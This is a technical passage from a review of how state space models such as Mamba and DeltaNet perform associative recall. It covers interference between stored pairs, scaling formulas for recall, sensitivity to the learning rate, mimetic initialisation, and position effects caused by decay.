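The experiments of Arora and colleagues don't show that mechanism determines the score either. Based already performs induction at width 16, since restoring the value brings the answer back, but the likelihood of the right answer is only 21.8%. The Mamba models of width 64, 128 and 256 all finish their recall in layer 0, but the wider ones still score higher. The closest to a controlled comparison is Mamba on ATR with and without its convolution. Removing the convolution switches Mamba from direct retrieval to induction between layers, and its accuracy at width 256 is slightly lower without it. Guessing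 from the grammar makes that comparison less clear, but nothing in it suggests that induction has more capacity.

### Interference between stored pairs

A state can run into trouble long before it runs out of bits, because the pairs in it interfere with each other. Suppose that a layer stores 32 pairs by adding them up, each value vector under a random key vector of length 1 with d entries. Reading with the key vector of C then returns

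3 + Σ (overlap between C and another key) × (that key's value)

The sum runs over the 31 other pairs. The overlap between two random key vectors is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√d. If the value vectors have length 1 and are unrelated to each other, their squared contributions add up to about 31/d, so the total noise has a size of about √(31/d):

| Entries in the key vector (d) | Typical overlap with one other key | Total noise | Value being read |
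|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 1 |

At d = 16, the noise is larger than the value, but the model can still get the answer right because the noise is spread over 31 other values. If the value vectors were all at right angles, the 3 would always score highest, since no other key overlaps with C as much as C does with itself. But a model with thousands of possible values has to fit them into a few hundred dimensions, so some wrong tokens will resemble the noise.

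*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* works out how often this leads to an error. In Mamba, the length of the key vector is the number N of state entries per channel, and the value vector has the width D of the model. The noise on the score of any one token is then about √(F / ND), where F is the number of pairs. The right token scores about 1. Among V tokens, the luckiest wrong one scores about √(2 ln V) times the typical noise. Comparing the two gives

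probability of recall ≈ Φ(√(ND / F) − √(2 ln V))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the bracketed number goes from clearly negative to clearly positive. A refined version for AR replaces F with F + N.

The formula is for a linear Mamba, but it describes trained models fairly well. In the linear models, accuracy depended on the product of N and D, as predicted. A full Mamba followed a similar curve and did somewhat better. The curve kept its predicted shape with vocabularies of up to 50,000 symbols and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, though accuracy fell faster with vocabulary size than predicted. The researchers always reported the best of several training runs because they wanted to measure how much a state can hold, not how reliably training reaches that capacity.

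We can use the formula to check whether state size limits the Mamba models of Arora and colleagues. In the table, we assume 32 pairs, 8,192 symbols and a single layer with N = 16, a common setting for Mamba.

| Width | Recall predicted by the formula | Likelihood of the right answer in the trained Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3% | 6.5% |
| 32 | 16% | 74.4% |
| 64 | 65% | 79.4% |
| 128 | 99% | 88.7% |
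| 256 | over 99.9% | 90.3% |

The comparison is rough because the trained models are nonlinear and likelihood isn't quite the same as accuracy. At width 32, the trained model does far better than the formula allows. This strengthens the conclusion that the wide models have room in their state for all 32 pairs, yet they still miss about one answer in ten. The one-layer Mamba of width 256 did no worse with half as much state in total, which supports the same conclusion.

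A small state explains Mamba's failure well at width 16 but poorly at width 256, where training is the more likely cause.

State size matters again when there are many more pairs. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* tested four pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on lists of random eight-letter keys and five-digit values. Accuracy fell for every model as the lists grew. The largest model held up best, but the other three did not rank in order of size.

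### How DeltaNet reduces interference

DeltaNet writes only the difference between the new value and what its state already returns for that key vector:

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

S is the state, k and v are the key and value vectors, and β is the strength of the write, which depends on the token.

Take two keys with an overlap of 0.25, and β = 1. The state holds the first value, u, under the first key, and the model now stores a second value, w, under the second. With plain linear attention, reading the second key returns w + 0.25u. DeltaNet notices that the second key already returns 0.25u, so it writes w − 0.25u. Reading the second key then gives

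0.25u + (w − 0.25u) = w

Reading the second key now returns its value without interference, but reading the first key gives u + 0.25 (w − 0.25u), or about 0.94u + 0.25w. DeltaNet corrects for older pairs when it writes a new one, but the new write still interferes with the older pairs. In a list of 32 pairs, it would read the last one back exactly, while earlier pairs would pick up noise from everything written after them.

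In the AR experiments, interference doesn't seem to be the main limit on DeltaNet's recall. The likelihood of the right answer is 66.7% at width 32, 85.3% at 64, 55.5% at 128 and 84.8% at 256. Interference should shrink as the model gets wider, so the drop at width 128 probably comes from how training went.

### Multi-query recall and the learning rate

The belief that SSMs lack the memory for recall comes in large part from *Zoology* (2024), by Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (not the Arora team behind the mechanistic study). *Zoology* introduced multi-query AR. According to Okpekpe and Orvieto, attention solved the task in every setting, whereas recurrent models needed a width roughly equal to the length of the string. *Zoology* gave theoretical and experimental arguments for this. It did not include Mamba, which the team covered only in a blog post.

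These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Okpekpe and Orvieto showed that the results depended heavily on the learning rate. They used strings of 64 to 512 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs, and trained each model for 50 passes over 100,000 examples. When they ran the original code with its learning rates unchanged, recurrent models did about as badly as before. With a finer search, all of them improved, and Mamba solved the task on strings much longer than its width. Mamba works at only a few learning rates, which the original search could easily miss.

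A learning rate doesn't change how much a state can hold, so wherever tuning alone took Mamba from failure to near-perfect recall, the state must already have been large enough. State size still matters, though. Hyena lagged behind attention at small widths even after tuning, and every recurrent model benefited from being wider.

Okpekpe and Orvieto also tested newer designs with one layer. Mamba-2 was slightly less sensitive to the learning rate than Mamba, and only DeltaNet was as robust as a Transformer. They suspect that decay causes the sensitivity. In Mamba, an early token's influence shrinks with every step, and so does the training signal for keeping it. DeltaNet's update doesn't have to shrink everything this way. However, DeltaNet's uneven scores in Arora and colleagues' experiments suggest that its training is not always so reliable.

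### Width and depth

Researchers often compare architectures at equal numbers of parameters, and a Mamba with the same width as a Transformer needs about twice as many layers to match it. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that this puts Mamba at a disadvantage. On the copying task of Jelassi and colleagues, they obtained these accuracies:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
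| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

The 24-layer Mamba has the same depth and width as the one in *Repeat After Me*, so those dimensions may explain part of the gap that paper reports.

The wide model copied perfectly, although its total state is smaller than the deep model's if each channel's state has the same size. Total state is then proportional to the number of layers times the width, which is 16,896 channels for the wide model and 24,576 for the deep one. The wide model does have a larger state in each layer, which could be read as support for the state-size explanation. But the counting bound concerns total state, so it can't explain this result.

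Recall may still depend on the state size of a single layer, for instance because one layer does most of the copying. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* found no such effect for associative recall, where the number of layers and the state size were interchangeable in its simplified models. The more likely explanation is that deep Mamba models are harder to train for these tasks.

### Starting Mamba as linear attention

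If training is the obstacle, a better starting point should help. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tested this by changing only the weights with which Mamba begins. They had noticed that Mamba models that failed to copy mostly looked at the recent past. When they replaced one of eight layers with attention, the model learnt to copy easily, and the attention layer looked all the way back to the original string. They therefore wanted a Mamba layer to start out resembling attention, and considered four changes:

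1. **Almost no decay.** They set A close to zero, so that the factor multiplying the old state is close to 1.
2. **A constant step size.** They set Δ close to 1 for every token. Together with the first change, this turns the state update into plain linear attention.
3. **Matching read and write vectors.** They made the matrices that produce B and C similar, so that a position reads from earlier positions with similar vectors.
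4. **A neutral convolution.** They let the convolution initially pass on each token without mixing in its neighbours.

None of this adds parameters or memory, and training can undo all of it.

They tried all 16 combinations on a 24-layer model, which they trained to copy strings of 50 characters and tested on strings of 100 and 300. In the original Mamba, only the first change made much difference, and the neutral convolution made copying somewhat worse. In Mamba-2, the first, third and fourth changes all helped, and together they often led to perfect copying.

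With the usual initialisation, Mamba-2 hardly benefited from a larger state. With the new initialisation, the length it could copy grew roughly in proportion to state size, as expected from the theory. A model with 32 state entries per channel did as well as a conventionally initialised model with 512. When trained on longer strings, the usual two-layer Mamba-2 struggled to copy 1,000 characters and failed at about 900 tokens on multi-query associative recall. With the new initialisation, it could copy about 4,000 characters and handle at least 1,800 tokens on the recall task.

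This is strong evidence that earlier experiments underestimated how much SSMs can hold. It also reconciles the two explanations, since extra state helps only once training can use it. But the state still limits recall, and even the improved models could not handle strings many times longer than those in training.

Pretraining on text seems to have a similar effect. A pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba, fine-tuned on copying or AR, did about as well as a new model with the special initialisation. In a 48-layer pretrained model, Trockman and colleagues found layers that already had little decay and similar read and write matrices. Copying the weights of one such layer into every layer of a new model made the new model much easier to train.

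This study and Okpekpe and Orvieto's don't establish whether better training changes the mechanism, because neither included interventions on activations. Trockman and colleagues compared the attention-like matrices. On copying, the layer with the new initialisation closely resembles the attention layer in the same position. On AR the resemblance is weaker, and they say only that the layer looks more capable of something like induction than an ordinary Mamba layer.

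Both studies mainly compare models that recall with models that don't. A Mamba that goes from near zero to 99% has acquired a mechanism, but we can't say that it has exchanged one for another. To find out whether the two initialisations lead to different mechanisms, one could train Mamba on AR with each until both succeed, then corrupt the key and restore the output of the convolution at each position. The neutral convolution is especially interesting here because the model would have to learn the mixing of neighbours that the usual one-layer mechanism relies on.

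### Selective gates and decay

So far, we have assumed that every pair in the list is equally likely to be retained. But in a real Mamba, writing a token also multiplies the old state by exp(ΔA), shrinking it, because the same step size Δ controls both the write and the decay.

A channel might write each pair once, with Δ = 0.1, and ignore all other tokens. If A = −1, each write leaves about 90% of the old content. After 31 more pairs, the first one retains e⁻³·¹, or about 4.5%, of its original strength, and interference from overlapping recent keys easily exceeds it. If A = −0.01, the first pair retains about 97%, although the channel writes just as strongly. This is why the first change Trockman and colleagues made matters so much for recall.

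Selectivity lets the model skip tokens it doesn't need, but this helps little with the list in an AR test, where the model has to keep every pair because it could need any of them. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang et al., 2025) studies the effect of selectivity on AR capacity. Like *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, it derives its bounds from the fact that a space of modest dimension has room for very many vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. The later paper claims tighter bounds, but its theory leaves out decay, so it doesn't predict which pairs a model forgets first.

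Position effects can help to identify why recall fails. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon Mamba 7B on lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", by repeating the beginning of one statement and asking for its last word. Recall was best at the start and end of the list and worst in the middle. This pattern doesn't fit random interference alone, which would make recall equally good throughout the list, or decay at the same rate in all channels, which would make recall improve steadily from the first statement to the last.

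Airlangga and colleagues attribute the good recall of early items to a small set of channels with very little decay. A channel qualified if more than 70% of its state entries kept at least 70% of their content from the first token to the last. These channels cluster in a few layers, particularly layer 17. When the researchers set the decay factor of these channels to zero during the first statement, recall of that statement dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect.

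The channels evidently matter, but the intervention doesn't quite show that they do so by preserving the statement over a long distance. Setting the factor to zero erases what a channel held before the current token, while the current token still enters. This could prevent the link between "Mike" and "Sara" from forming within the first statement, leaving nothing to preserve.

Items at the end of the list have had less time to decay. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall for all items, especially these recent ones, as expected if their advantage came from being recent.

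The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Airlangga and colleagues report that repetition changes the step sizes and so speeds up forgetting. Repeating the verb also makes the statements more alike, which should increase interference, so faster forgetting may not fully explain the deeper dip.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with a pure capacity limit. Mamba normally starts with an empty state. When they instead filled the state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1, without retraining the model, recall in the middle of the list improved. The state was the same size and part of it now held noise, so the normal model was evidently not using its state as well as it could.

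Mamba also appears to forget some kinds of token more than others. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct a text from Mamba's state alone. The reconstructions lost substantially more information about mathematical tokens, names of organisations and non-standard dialects of English than about other text. A token that the network fails to reconstruct may still be in the state in a form that Mamba itself can read. But if the loss is real, it affects numbers and names, which people often ask a model to look up.
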